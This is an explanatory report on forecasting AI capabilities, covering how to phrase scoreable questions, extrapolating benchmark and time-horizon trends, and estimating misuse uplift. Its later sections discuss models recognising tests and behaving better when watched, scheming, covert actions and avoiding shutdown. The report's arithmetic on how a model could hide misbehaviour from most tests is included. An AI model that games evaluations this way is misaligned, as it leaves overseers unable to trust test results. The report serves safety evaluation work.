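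Much of the disagreement was about what would happen after the period the questions covered. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 (the worried group gave this an 88% chance and the sceptics 90%). But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Someone who expects humans to stay in control for four more centuries has little reason to be alarmed by a benchmark result in 2030. So the participants found that many popular topics, such as AI's near-term economic effects and progress in various capabilities, made weak cruxes.

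One strong crux for both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps but said that a real demonstration would change their minds. The worried participants already expected such capabilities, so they would learn less from a "yes", but a "no" after years of progress would reassure them.

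Each group had only eleven members, and the worried group came largely through the project's funder and the effective altruism movement, so the 5% figure could easily change with different participants. The reason for the shared crux seems more likely to last, since it depends on how the two groups weigh evidence, not on a precise number. The participants also found it highly informative to ask whether their peers would change their minds over time, but a government can do little with that question until those peers have seen some evidence.

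The worried group's reasoning about a "no" holds only if the testers tried hard enough. A forecaster can partly ensure that they do by wording the question carefully.

### Turning an idea into a scoreable question

Situational awareness is a good topic for a safety forecast, but the question "Will models be situationally aware by the end of 2027?" is too vague to score. A reader who thinks mainly of factual knowledge might say models passed this point years ago, while another who requires reliable recognition of every stage of development might still say "no" in 2035.

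The question writers who worked with McCaslin and colleagues drafted several versions of each idea and compared how much of the original idea each version captured and whether anyone could settle it in practice. They also invented cases in which a version would resolve "yes" although the event had not really happened, or "no" although it had. Finally, they tried to spare forecasters needless mental effort, which matters when a question is half a page long.

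One of their experts had proposed a similar idea, the development of "advanced, planning, strategically-aware AI" as the researcher Joe Carlsmith defines it. They turned this into a question about whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident that such an AI existed. If he was unavailable, a panel would decide. This wording keeps the whole concept, and the question takes almost no effort to settle. But forecasters have to predict one man's opinion, and the answer would be "no" even if he were 85% confident.

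A test doesn't depend on one person's opinion, but it measures only part of the concept. The question writer has to make at least six choices, and each involves a tradeoff.

| Choice | Example | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The model sorts transcripts into tests and real use | Knowledge of how developers build models, and whether the model applies it to itself |
| Threshold | It recognises at least 90% of the tests | A model that recognises 88%, which may be just as dangerous |
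| False-alarm rate | It mistakes at most 5% of real conversations for tests | A skilled but suspicious model that gives too many false alarms |
| Elicitation effort | The best of 20 prompts, without further training | Any ability that only further training would bring out |
| Judge | METR or the UK government's AI Security Institute | Results from companies and other researchers |
| Date | The judge publishes by December 31, 2027 | Models that come out too late in the year for testing |

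**The choice of test** matters most. Sorting transcripts tests only one of the three conditions in the definition of situational awareness, the model's ability to recognise the stage it is in, and only one distinction within that. A model that can recognise a test in someone else's transcript may still not notice when it is taking one. Researchers could instead ask the model during its own tests whether it is being tested, but the question itself may reveal the answer.

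When the sample is small, a model can land on the wrong side of the threshold by chance. If the judge uses 500 test transcripts, a model that would recognise 89% of them in the long run still has about a one in four chance of reaching 90%. Using more transcripts reduces this problem, and fixing the number in advance stops anyone from testing until a lucky result turns up. The threshold also determines how much the answer can teach us. If current models have already passed it, the answer is certain, so q(1 − q) is zero and nobody learns anything. If only a perfect model would pass, a "yes" would be very informative but is very unlikely.

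**False alarms.** Without a limit on false alarms, a model could score 100% by labelling every transcript a test. The right limit depends on which risk concerns the forecaster. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a test. Out of 100,000 conversations, a model that just meets both conditions would recognise 90 of the 100 tests and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. Even with so many false alarms, a model could hide misbehaviour from most tests by behaving well whenever it labelled a conversation a test. It would avoid misbehaving in nine tests out of ten and give up only one in twenty opportunities to misbehave outside tests. A safety researcher may therefore want to accept more false alarms than an engineer would.

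**Elicitation effort.** The experiments with EvalDetectBench showed that prompts can change results a lot, so if a question doesn't specify them, its outcome depends partly on how hard the judge tried to find good ones. A strict budget for trying prompts makes results comparable across models. A generous budget better shows what a model can do at its best, which is the question that matters for safety, but it costs more to run and makes the outcome harder to forecast. The judge should also choose the prompts using transcripts separate from those used for scoring, because the best of 20 prompts may have come out ahead by luck.

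The last two choices share a problem, which is that the judge may never run the test. The question would then resolve "no" for lack of money or interest. It is better to get the judge's agreement beforehand and to declare the question void if no test takes place. A complete version could read:

> By December 31, 2027, will METR or the UK government's AI Security Institute publish a test in which a publicly available model recognises at least 90% of 500 test transcripts and wrongly labels at most 5% of 500 real-use transcripts as tests? The transcripts must be new to the model. The tester may use the best of up to 20 prompts, chosen using other transcripts, but may not train the model further. If neither organisation publishes such a test by that date, the question is void.

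Other capability questions need a rule for how many failures justify a "no". Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the absence of a capability as a statistical hypothesis, with a stated success rate p₀ that would be too dangerous and a stated number of independent trials n. If a model fails every time, the trials rule out a success rate of p₀ or more with 95% confidence when

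(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Ruling out a 5% success rate with 95% confidence takes 59 failures in a row, and ruling out a 1% rate takes 299. For exploit writing, an attacker with a 5% success rate would also need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one working exploit. Ten failures are too few to rule out either rate, so the resolution criteria should allow a "not enough evidence" outcome if a tester stops there.

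The finished question about situational awareness is less interesting than the original, and a "yes" would change fewer minds. A writer could make a "yes" more meaningful by adding conditions with "and", such as requiring the model to also answer detailed questions about its own training, but each added condition makes a "yes" less likely. Conditions added with "or" have the opposite effects. Asking several separate questions is usually better, because the answers show which parts of the concept have appeared, and forecasters can also estimate the chance that all the parts appear together.

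### Two questions that missed their mark

Letting people's opinions settle a question can cause confusion even when the rule is precise. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave its members descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The first published account of the results stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a world closest to the rapid scenario. titotal, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained in a detailed critique that the panel's organisers had asked something else. Three different questions had become mixed up:

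1. What is the probability that progress will be rapid?
2. What is the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer in 2030?
3. What percentage of the panel will answer "rapid" in 2030?

The organisers asked the third question, described it in a footnote as something like the second, and reported the results as if they had asked the first.

These have different correct answers even for a perfectly rational forecaster. In titotal's example, an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert also thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if it isn't. The answer to the second question is then

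0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%

which is well above the expert's own belief of 23%.

The best answer to the third question also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose another expert gives rapid progress the same 23% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to answer "rapid" if progress is rapid and 10% to do so otherwise. Under a penalty on squared error, which the panel uses, the best answer is the average of the two percentages weighted by their probabilities, about 26%. Under a penalty on absolute error, it is 10%, the more likely of the two outcomes. An answer of 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel and gives rapid progress a 50% chance, or from someone who expects the panel to split evenly whether or not progress is rapid.

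Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and did not end with a reminder of what to estimate. One superforecaster who took part admitted misreading it. The organisers have corrected their report, which now gives 23% as the share of the panel that the average expert expects to choose "rapid". But nobody can tell which question each respondent had in mind, so the figure is poor evidence of what experts believe about AI progress.

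The organisers had sensible reasons for their wording. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a direct question would have no agreed answer to score, but the panel's votes can be counted. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, added that the wording helps separate a person's own views from those of the panel. Someone who will call progress rapid no matter what happens can still usefully forecast what the others will say. Karger also pointed out that each of the report's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that the error does not invalidate them. titotal suggested asking for the direct probability as well, and then for either the panel's most common answer or the share of the panel that will agree with the forecaster. This takes respondents longer, but it gives researchers both the respondents' own beliefs and a forecast they can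 score.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the slow one includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, which Bouchard considers very unlikely. Respondents who expected less progress had no option that matched their view. Offering this scenario as the lowest option may also have pushed everyone's answers upwards.

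The panel's question about governments restricting AI releases had a different problem. It asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed on June 10, 2026, the US issued a directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the question stayed open because both models were already out. Nobody seems to have misunderstood the question, and the organisers applied the criteria correctly.

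The Forecasting Research Institute reports that forecasters who expected a late date argued, among other things, that governments typically regulate how people deploy and use a product and seldom stop its publication. The June directive roughly fit this pattern. These forecasters could therefore be right about the question even though a government has already done much of what a casual reader would think it was about. The median forecast, a 50% chance by 2030, does not measure the chance that a government will step in against a dangerous model.

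Two questions would have handled this case better, one on initial releases and one on later restrictions affecting some minimum share of users. A single question on any order that "delays, withdraws or limits access to" a system would also have covered it, but then a minor sanctions rule affecting a few users might count. People could also disagree about whether an export-control directive was issued on safety grounds. Organisers should not change the criteria once forecasts are in, since that would score people on a question they never answered. They can still add a new question, and report the near miss alongside the old one, as the Institute did.

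### Whether to publish the question

A well-written capability question specifies what would count as progress, how to measure it and roughly how hard it would be to achieve. Developers could use this as a target, so some safety researchers hesitate to discuss capabilities in public, or reassure themselves that the companies' own researchers have already thought of everything they could say.

Cameron D. (2026), in *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, rejects that reassurance. Knowing more about a subject doesn't mean having had every useful idea about it. Some problems have what Cameron D. calls a high surface area, meaning that they have many interlocking parts, connections to other fields, and several lines of thought that might plausibly help. An outsider working on such a problem can easily hit on something that insiders have missed. Cameron D. does not know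 what researchers should do about this, and allows that the answer may be nothing. The argument shows that publication can do harm, but not how much harm it does.

Withholding predictions also has drawbacks. In *Seth Herd's Shortform*, Herd suggests that debates about AI timelines and strategy are confused because people keep their concrete predictions about how advanced AI will work to themselves, for fear of speeding up its development if they are right. The people who understand the technology best would then be the least likely to speak. This would seriously harm forecasting, because the public record would overrepresent people who understand it less well.

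Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) made a fuller case for openness. Christiano expected most of the risk over the following few years to come from AI taking humanity by surprise. Developers who underestimate their models will spend too little on security, and may wrongly believe that a model can't tell a test from the real world. Governments respond largely to what AI can visibly do. The people advancing AI fastest have the least to learn from published evaluations, because they already know their models well. Christiano guessed that the benefits of sharing such information are five to ten times the harm from faster progress, but called this a wild guess.

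Christiano based part of that guess on an estimate that speeding up AI progress by one day through better AI agents would slow later progress by about half a day, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. A later day of preparation, with powerful models available to study, might be worth twice as much as a day in 2023, so the loss and the gain would cancel out. These numbers did not come from measurements, and Christiano had supported the founding of the evaluation team, now METR, whose work was under discussion. His argument was also more about sharing test results than inventing new questions, where Cameron D.'s worry about fresh ideas is stronger.

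Whether the risk of publishing a question is justified also depends on how useful the answer would be. Suppose that publishing a question leads a government to start work on a safeguard six months earlier, but also brings the capability forward by two weeks. The government still gains five and a half months. If nobody would act on the answer, the capability arrives two weeks earlier with no benefit, so a question with little value is not worth even a small risk.

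Forecasters can also publish some parts of a question and withhold others. A government needs to know the outcome, threshold, judge and date to prepare, and these give developers little help beyond a goal that most of them could have set themselves. The prompts and tools that draw out the best performance are more useful to a developer, so the question's writer can leave them with the judge in a sealed document that nobody may change once forecasting begins. In the example about situational awareness, the judge should also keep the 1,000 transcripts private, because they could otherwise end up in the next model's training data and teach it what a test looks like.

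## Extending trends in test scores

Once a question specifies a test, a threshold and a date, the easiest way to forecast the answer is to extend the trend in earlier models' scores. A straight line soon gives impossible results. If the best score on a test rises from 10% to 30% in a year, a straight line reaches 90% four years after the 10% score and 110% after five.

Forecasters usually extend the odds instead, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A score of 10% means odds of 0.111 (1 to 9) and a score of 30% means 0.429 (3 to 7), so the odds grew by a factor of 3.86 over the year. Another year at the same pace would bring them to 1.65, a score of 62%.

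| Years after the first score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 110% |
| Constant growth in odds | 10% | 30% | 62% | 86% | 96% | 99% |

If the odds grow by a constant factor each year, the score follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, fastest around 50%, and slowly again near the top. The score at time t is σ(at + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), b sets the starting point, and the odds grow by a factor of e^a each year (here a is 1.35). This shape makes sense if models improve steadily and the test has a few easy tasks, many of middling difficulty and a few very hard ones, but not every test has that mix.

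The basic formula also assumes that a useless model scores 0% and a perfect one 100%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25%, and errors in the answer key may keep even a perfect model at 95%. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI corrects for this on one of its tests by subtracting the guessing rate from the raw score and dividing by the difference between the ceiling and the guessing rate. With a guessing rate of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%. No correction helps much at the very top of the curve, where one lucky answer on a 100-question test could raise the score from 98 to 99 and double the odds.

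### Forecasts from release dates

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of forecasting the best score that any model would reach. Two of these take one step, fitting an S-curve directly to the scores of the leading models:

score = σ(ax + b)

Here x is either a model's release date or the amount of computation its developer used to train it. The other four take two steps, passing through a measure of general ability, z:

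z = cx + d

score = σ(ez + f)

One choice for z was Elo, a model's rating on LMArena (then called Chatbot Arena). The other was PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models. Earlier research had found that PC-1 alone accounts for about 80% of the variation in scores.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives σ(ecx + ed + f), which is an S-curve in x, as in the one-step version. Any advantage of the two-step methods therefore comes from the data they use, not from the shape of the curve. The one-step methods use only the few models that led the field when they came out, while the two-step methods also use all the weaker models to estimate how general ability translates into a test score.

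The backtest covered 38 models and six benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group, and predicted the leading scores in the second. They then fitted each method to the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on. An error of 0.08 in the results means a typical miss of about 8 percentage points.

| Route to the score | Starting from computation | Starting from release date |
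|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The two best routes start from the release date and pass through general ability. But an extra step can also make forecasts less accurate, as the error of 0.197 for computation and Elo shows. The ranking may be partly due to luck, because each period had few leading models. Some periods were only two months long, so these errors are a poor guide to how far off a forecast for the following year would be.

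For their real forecasts, the researchers used release dates and Elo, because companies had mostly stopped publishing how much computation they use. They made a low-elicitation forecast from 17 models that they ran with simple tools, and a high-elicitation forecast that added the best publicly reported results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with the simple tools, but 62.2% with the best public ones.

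| Test | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 | Date of a very strong score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 54% | 87% | 90% by March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (cybersecurity problems) | 55% | 66% | 90% by December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; experts score 1) | 0.73 | No forecast | 1 by December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

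The dates for the first two tests assume high elicitation, meaning that people try hard to get good results from the models. On SWE-bench, the high- and low-elicitation forecasts for January 2026 are 33 points apart, about four times the typical error in the backtest. The assumed level of elicitation therefore mattered much more than the choice among the better forecasting methods.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 allows a partial check on the software forecast. Aaron Staley, replying to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, put the best SWE-bench score at 75%, about ten points below what the *AI 2027* scenario had projected for the end of that month. That score was already 21 points above the low forecast for January 2026. It was close to the path of the high forecast, which rises from 87% in January to 90% around March and, extended backwards, gives between 76% and 79% for August.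 The cyber and AI research forecasts remain unchecked, and a full check needs January 2026 scores on all three tests from agents with comparable tools.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative. Nearly all the AI models they studied predated reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The high forecast is the natural starting point for a safety question anyway, since attackers will not limit themselves to simple tools.

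### Measures that outlast a single test

A test stops being useful once the best models pass nearly all of it, so forecasters want a scale that survives the move to harder tests. One such scale is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long the successful ones take. It runs each model six times on each task, then fits an S-curve in which success becomes less likely as the human time t gets longer:

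P(success) = σ(k(ln h − ln t))

Here h is the 50% time horizon and k measures how sharply success falls with task length. For GPT-5, tdo lists a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two figures determine the curve and give a k of about 0.8. The model should therefore complete about 26% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of tasks that take 12.5 hours.

Retrying helps an attacker only when failures are due to chance. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each of six attempts had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one would succeed on 98% of tasks, but GPT-5 succeeded at least once on only about two thirds. The earlier formula for repeated attempts therefore overstates how much retrying helps on tasks like these.

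METR first estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's later estimate of the doubling time, for models released after 2023, as 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length. According to Metavert, reviewers also rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours as cheating.

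METR has since extended its tests. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models still do worse on tasks requiring judgment than on coding. One task was to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

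The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models after changing its set of tasks, and the new figures mostly fell within the old intervals. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. This is 1.2 doublings, which at the current pace would shift the forecast date for reaching a threshold by about five months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might bias the doubling time itself.

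Increasing the horizon by the same multiple is also harder at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used data from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate the shape of the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rises from 2-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who fits a trend while models' horizons are between 2 and 30 minutes will underestimate how hard later progress is.

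Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons measured on tests are far too long for real work. Naam converted the best models' scores on a capability index into an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. Internal data suggested horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The gap is smaller when the same models are compared in both settings, but the test horizons are still 33 and 41 times as long. Some of the gap may come from real tasks that are impossible as described. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which drastically shortens its horizon. Even so, a 12-hour horizon on tests does not show that a model can replace 12 hours of a professional's work.

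A capability index is the main alternative to time horizons. It rests on a formula that psychologists use for exams:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If enough models take both an old test and a new one, the formula can put all the questions and models on one scale, and an old model's score stays comparable with a new one's. On Epoch AI's version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so a doubling time would be meaningless, and forecasters extend the index in points per year. It also averages over many skills, so a model could improve greatly at exploits alone while its index barely moved.

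### When the trend changes pace

A small change in the assumed doubling time makes a big difference within a year. At the start of 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours.

| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 16 hours |
| 158 days | 25 hours |
| 129 days | 36 hours |
| 104 days | 57 hours |

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes making this forecast in January. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised the median to 24 in case progress had sped up, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, only two and a half months after the release of the previous leader, and Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too low. As Cotra acknowledged, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 95% interval for the new model ran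 from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is consistent with anything from almost no progress to more than a year's worth.

Epoch AI tested more systematically whether progress had accelerated. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, to each of four measures of capability, and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. On the capability index, time horizons and a mathematics index, two straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest (for time horizons, the lines run through the logarithms). Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, a programming test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not concentrated on that kind of task, whereas mathematics and programming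 are easy to train for because a computer can check the answers. Several accelerating curves fitted nearly as well as the paired lines, so it was unclear from the data whether the faster pace would hold or increase further.

The answer may depend partly on which company is in the lead. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, breaks the index down by company. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, perhaps through the same change in training, rather than the whole field speeding up twice. A forecaster who multiplied the two accelerations would expect progress at four times the original pace, which nobody has observed.

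The sharpest recent change is in pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that came next. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code that they had not seen. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. The typical p used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

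Anyone who extended the old line in January would have been badly wrong about the loss by autumn, but it is much less clear that they would have been wrong about what models can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. But loss leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. For example, Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

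In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. The loss broke from its trend, while the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, the MCI, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis from a METR note of December 5, that models differ in how much they benefit from producing many tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts a single token, but on most tests the model can write out long reasoning first, so loss and test scores need not improve equally.

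Whether the faster fall in loss will last depends on its cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the benefit of two years' research at once. If so, the pace should drop again once those gains are used up. If the cause is AI speeding up AI research, the pace may hold or increase. The next few models and the loss curve Anthropic has published will help to distinguish these explanations. Until then, a forecaster can extend both the slow and the fast trend and state a probability for each, which represents the uncertainty better than a single line between them. For time horizons, *METR Time Horizons* put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, down from seven. A regulator deciding when to start building a safeguard needs to see both forecasts, because a year multiplies the horizon by about 11 at the new pace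 and by 3.3 at the old one.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Sometimes every model scores close to zero on a test for years, and then one does well. Researchers call such abilities emergent. If they really come without warning, there is no trend to extend. As Pimpale and colleagues note, however, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed in 2023 that a jump under one scoring rule can be smooth progress under another. Take a task with ten steps, on a test that gives credit only when all ten are right:

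| Chance of getting each step right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing the task | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 11% | 35% | 60% |

The model improves steadily, but its score hardly moves until it gets about 70% of the steps right. A test that also gave credit for individual steps would have provided plenty of warning.

Too few attempts can hide progress in a similar way. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of failing 100 times in a row. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied how the number of attempts, k, affects forecasts. They used the Pythia family of small models and two sets of mathematics problems, and fitted the formula

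−ln(pass@k) = E + A/C^α

where pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, C is the computation used in training, and E, A and α depend on k. On the easier set, E was about 2 for a single attempt, which means that the success rate could never exceed e^(−2), or 14%, however much computation went into training. With 100 attempts or more, E was practically zero, and this ceiling disappeared.

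The formula gave useful forecasts only when the largest model in the fit had used at least about 1% of the target model's computation. The researchers also tried predicting success from the probability that a model gives to a correct worked solution, which can be measured even if the model never solves a problem. The formula's parameters then stayed stable with models that used as little as 1/100,000 of the target's computation, but the forecasts were about as accurate as before. The 14% ceiling applied to one family of models, and models with better training now solve nearly all of these problems on the first attempt.

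Some jumps in test scores have causes other than the scoring. Reasoning models brought a one-off gain that appears in three different measures and came from a new training method. Better tools nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench without any change to the model. Careful scoring of earlier models with simple tools would not have predicted either gain.

A jump in scores that comes from all-or-nothing scoring can still reflect a real jump in danger, because partial success is often useless in practice too. An exploit that is 90% correct usually doesn't run. If an attack needs ten steps, the danger rises as abruptly as the chance of completing the task in the table. Forecasters should therefore use the smooth measure to anticipate the danger and the all-or-nothing measure to estimate when it will arrive.

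### From a public score to a dangerous capability

A safety question usually concerns what people could do with a model, and public tests rarely measure that. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a way to get from one to the other. They define uplift as a ratio:

U = performance with the model / performance without it

People in both groups can use ordinary resources such as web search, so U shows what the model adds to them. Measuring it can take months, and new models come out much faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest predicting it from public scores with a regression:

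U ≈ β₀ + β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Each B is a new model's score on a public test, and researchers would estimate the weights β from past uplift studies. (The constant β₀ is implicit in the original.) The tests for biology might be graduate-level exams and a measure of how reliably a model follows instructions, while those for cyberattacks might be coding tests and exploit-writing challenges. Researchers would run full uplift studies only as spot checks and on models whose predicted uplift crosses a threshold.

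Estimating the weights requires public test scores and uplift results for many models, with uplift measured on the same task, with similar participants and the same tools. No such dataset exists. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations, four of which give no figure for uplift. The longest comparable series covers three models on a virus reconstruction task, where uplift was 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. A regression with two public tests and a constant has three weights, so it would fit three models perfectly whatever the numbers were, and nobody could tell how wrong the next prediction might be.

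The results are also noisy. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an uplift of 2.1 for participants drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, but a later Anthropic study of a similar task gave 1.5 for the same model. That gap is as large as many differences between models. More studies would reduce the noise, but because public scores tend to rise together, it would still be hard to tell which tests matter for uplift. If a developer improved a model on just one of those tests, the prediction could be wrong.

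If people complete 25% of a task without the model, the ratio U cannot exceed 4, yet Vaccaro and colleagues give 5 as an example of the smallest uplift that a study should be able to detect. If people complete none of the task without the model, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues sensibly treat an infinite U as an alarm, because the model has enabled something new, but a regression cannot use it. It would be simpler to predict the success rate of people using the model by fitting an S-curve, and then compare it with the unaided rate.

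Even a good regression would predict uplift only on the task that participants did, which is a harmless substitute because researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues would rate how similar the two tasks are and use that rating to estimate whether uplift on one predicts uplift on the other. In their worked example, a similarity of 0.78 gives an 88% chance that the substitute is valid. The numbers are only illustrative, and the same formula gives a 68% chance to a substitute with no similarity. The standard for validity is also low, since it requires a correlation of just 0.25, at which uplift on the substitute explains about 6% of the variation in uplift on the real task.

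Scores on science questions are an even less direct measure of practical harm, because a novice also has to work out what to ask, notice when the model is wrong, and do the laboratory work. If a novice has a 30% chance of success at each of a project's four stages, the overall chance is 0.8%. A model that answers every question perfectly might make the planning stage certain to succeed. That would raise the overall chance to 2.7%, the most that better planning alone can achieve. A model that raised the chance at all four stages to 60% would raise the overall chance to 13%, but a written exam does not test whether a model can help someone with laboratory work.

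Tests come closest to the harmful act itself for cyberattack, because a tester can let a model attack a copy of a real system on an isolated computer, without human participants. Extending a trend in scores on realistic tests such as Cybench therefore gives fairly direct evidence about a dangerous capability. For biological weapons, the same method is mostly useful for deciding when to run the next round of uplift studies.

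## Forecasting situational awareness

Trends in situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is, how developers build and test it, and which stage it is in now, are harder to extend than trends in hacking scores. Testers broadly agree on what a successful attack is, but not on what counts as situational awareness. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes four skills: inferring causes, recognising attempts at misuse, planning ahead, and judging which stage of a model's life a text comes from. Only the last is part of Berglund and colleagues' definition. The benchmark's planning tasks involve stacking coloured blocks, so a model could improve its score without learning anything about itself.

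Because there is no agreed score for situational awareness, researchers have studied a simpler ability that it depends on, tested directly whether models can tell tests from real use, and looked for signs of this ability in the models' internal activity. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it, which is another difficulty for all three approaches.

### How awareness changes a test result

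Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, express the problem as a difference:

ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is how often a behaviour occurs in tests and P_D is how often it occurs in real use. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer will accept up to 10% in real use. If the model schemes 20 percentage points less often when it is in a test, ED is −0.20, and the rate in real use is 0.05 + 0.20, or 25%. The model passes the test although its true rate is two and a half times the limit.

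More testing of the same kind doesn't show whether a model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. Suppose half of a tester's runs are obvious tests and half look like real use, and the tester reports only the overall average. A model that misbehaves in every realistic run and in no obvious test scores 50%, the same as a model that misbehaves half the time in both settings. The tester needs to report results for each setting separately to distinguish the two. Even without separate results, a test can show that a model has a capability, such as when it writes a working exploit.

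No test can observe P_D, so researchers change what the model believes about its situation. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. A model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and fewer when they introduced reasoning about being in a test. Training against scheming had also made the models more situationally aware, so part of their apparent improvement may have come from recognising tests.

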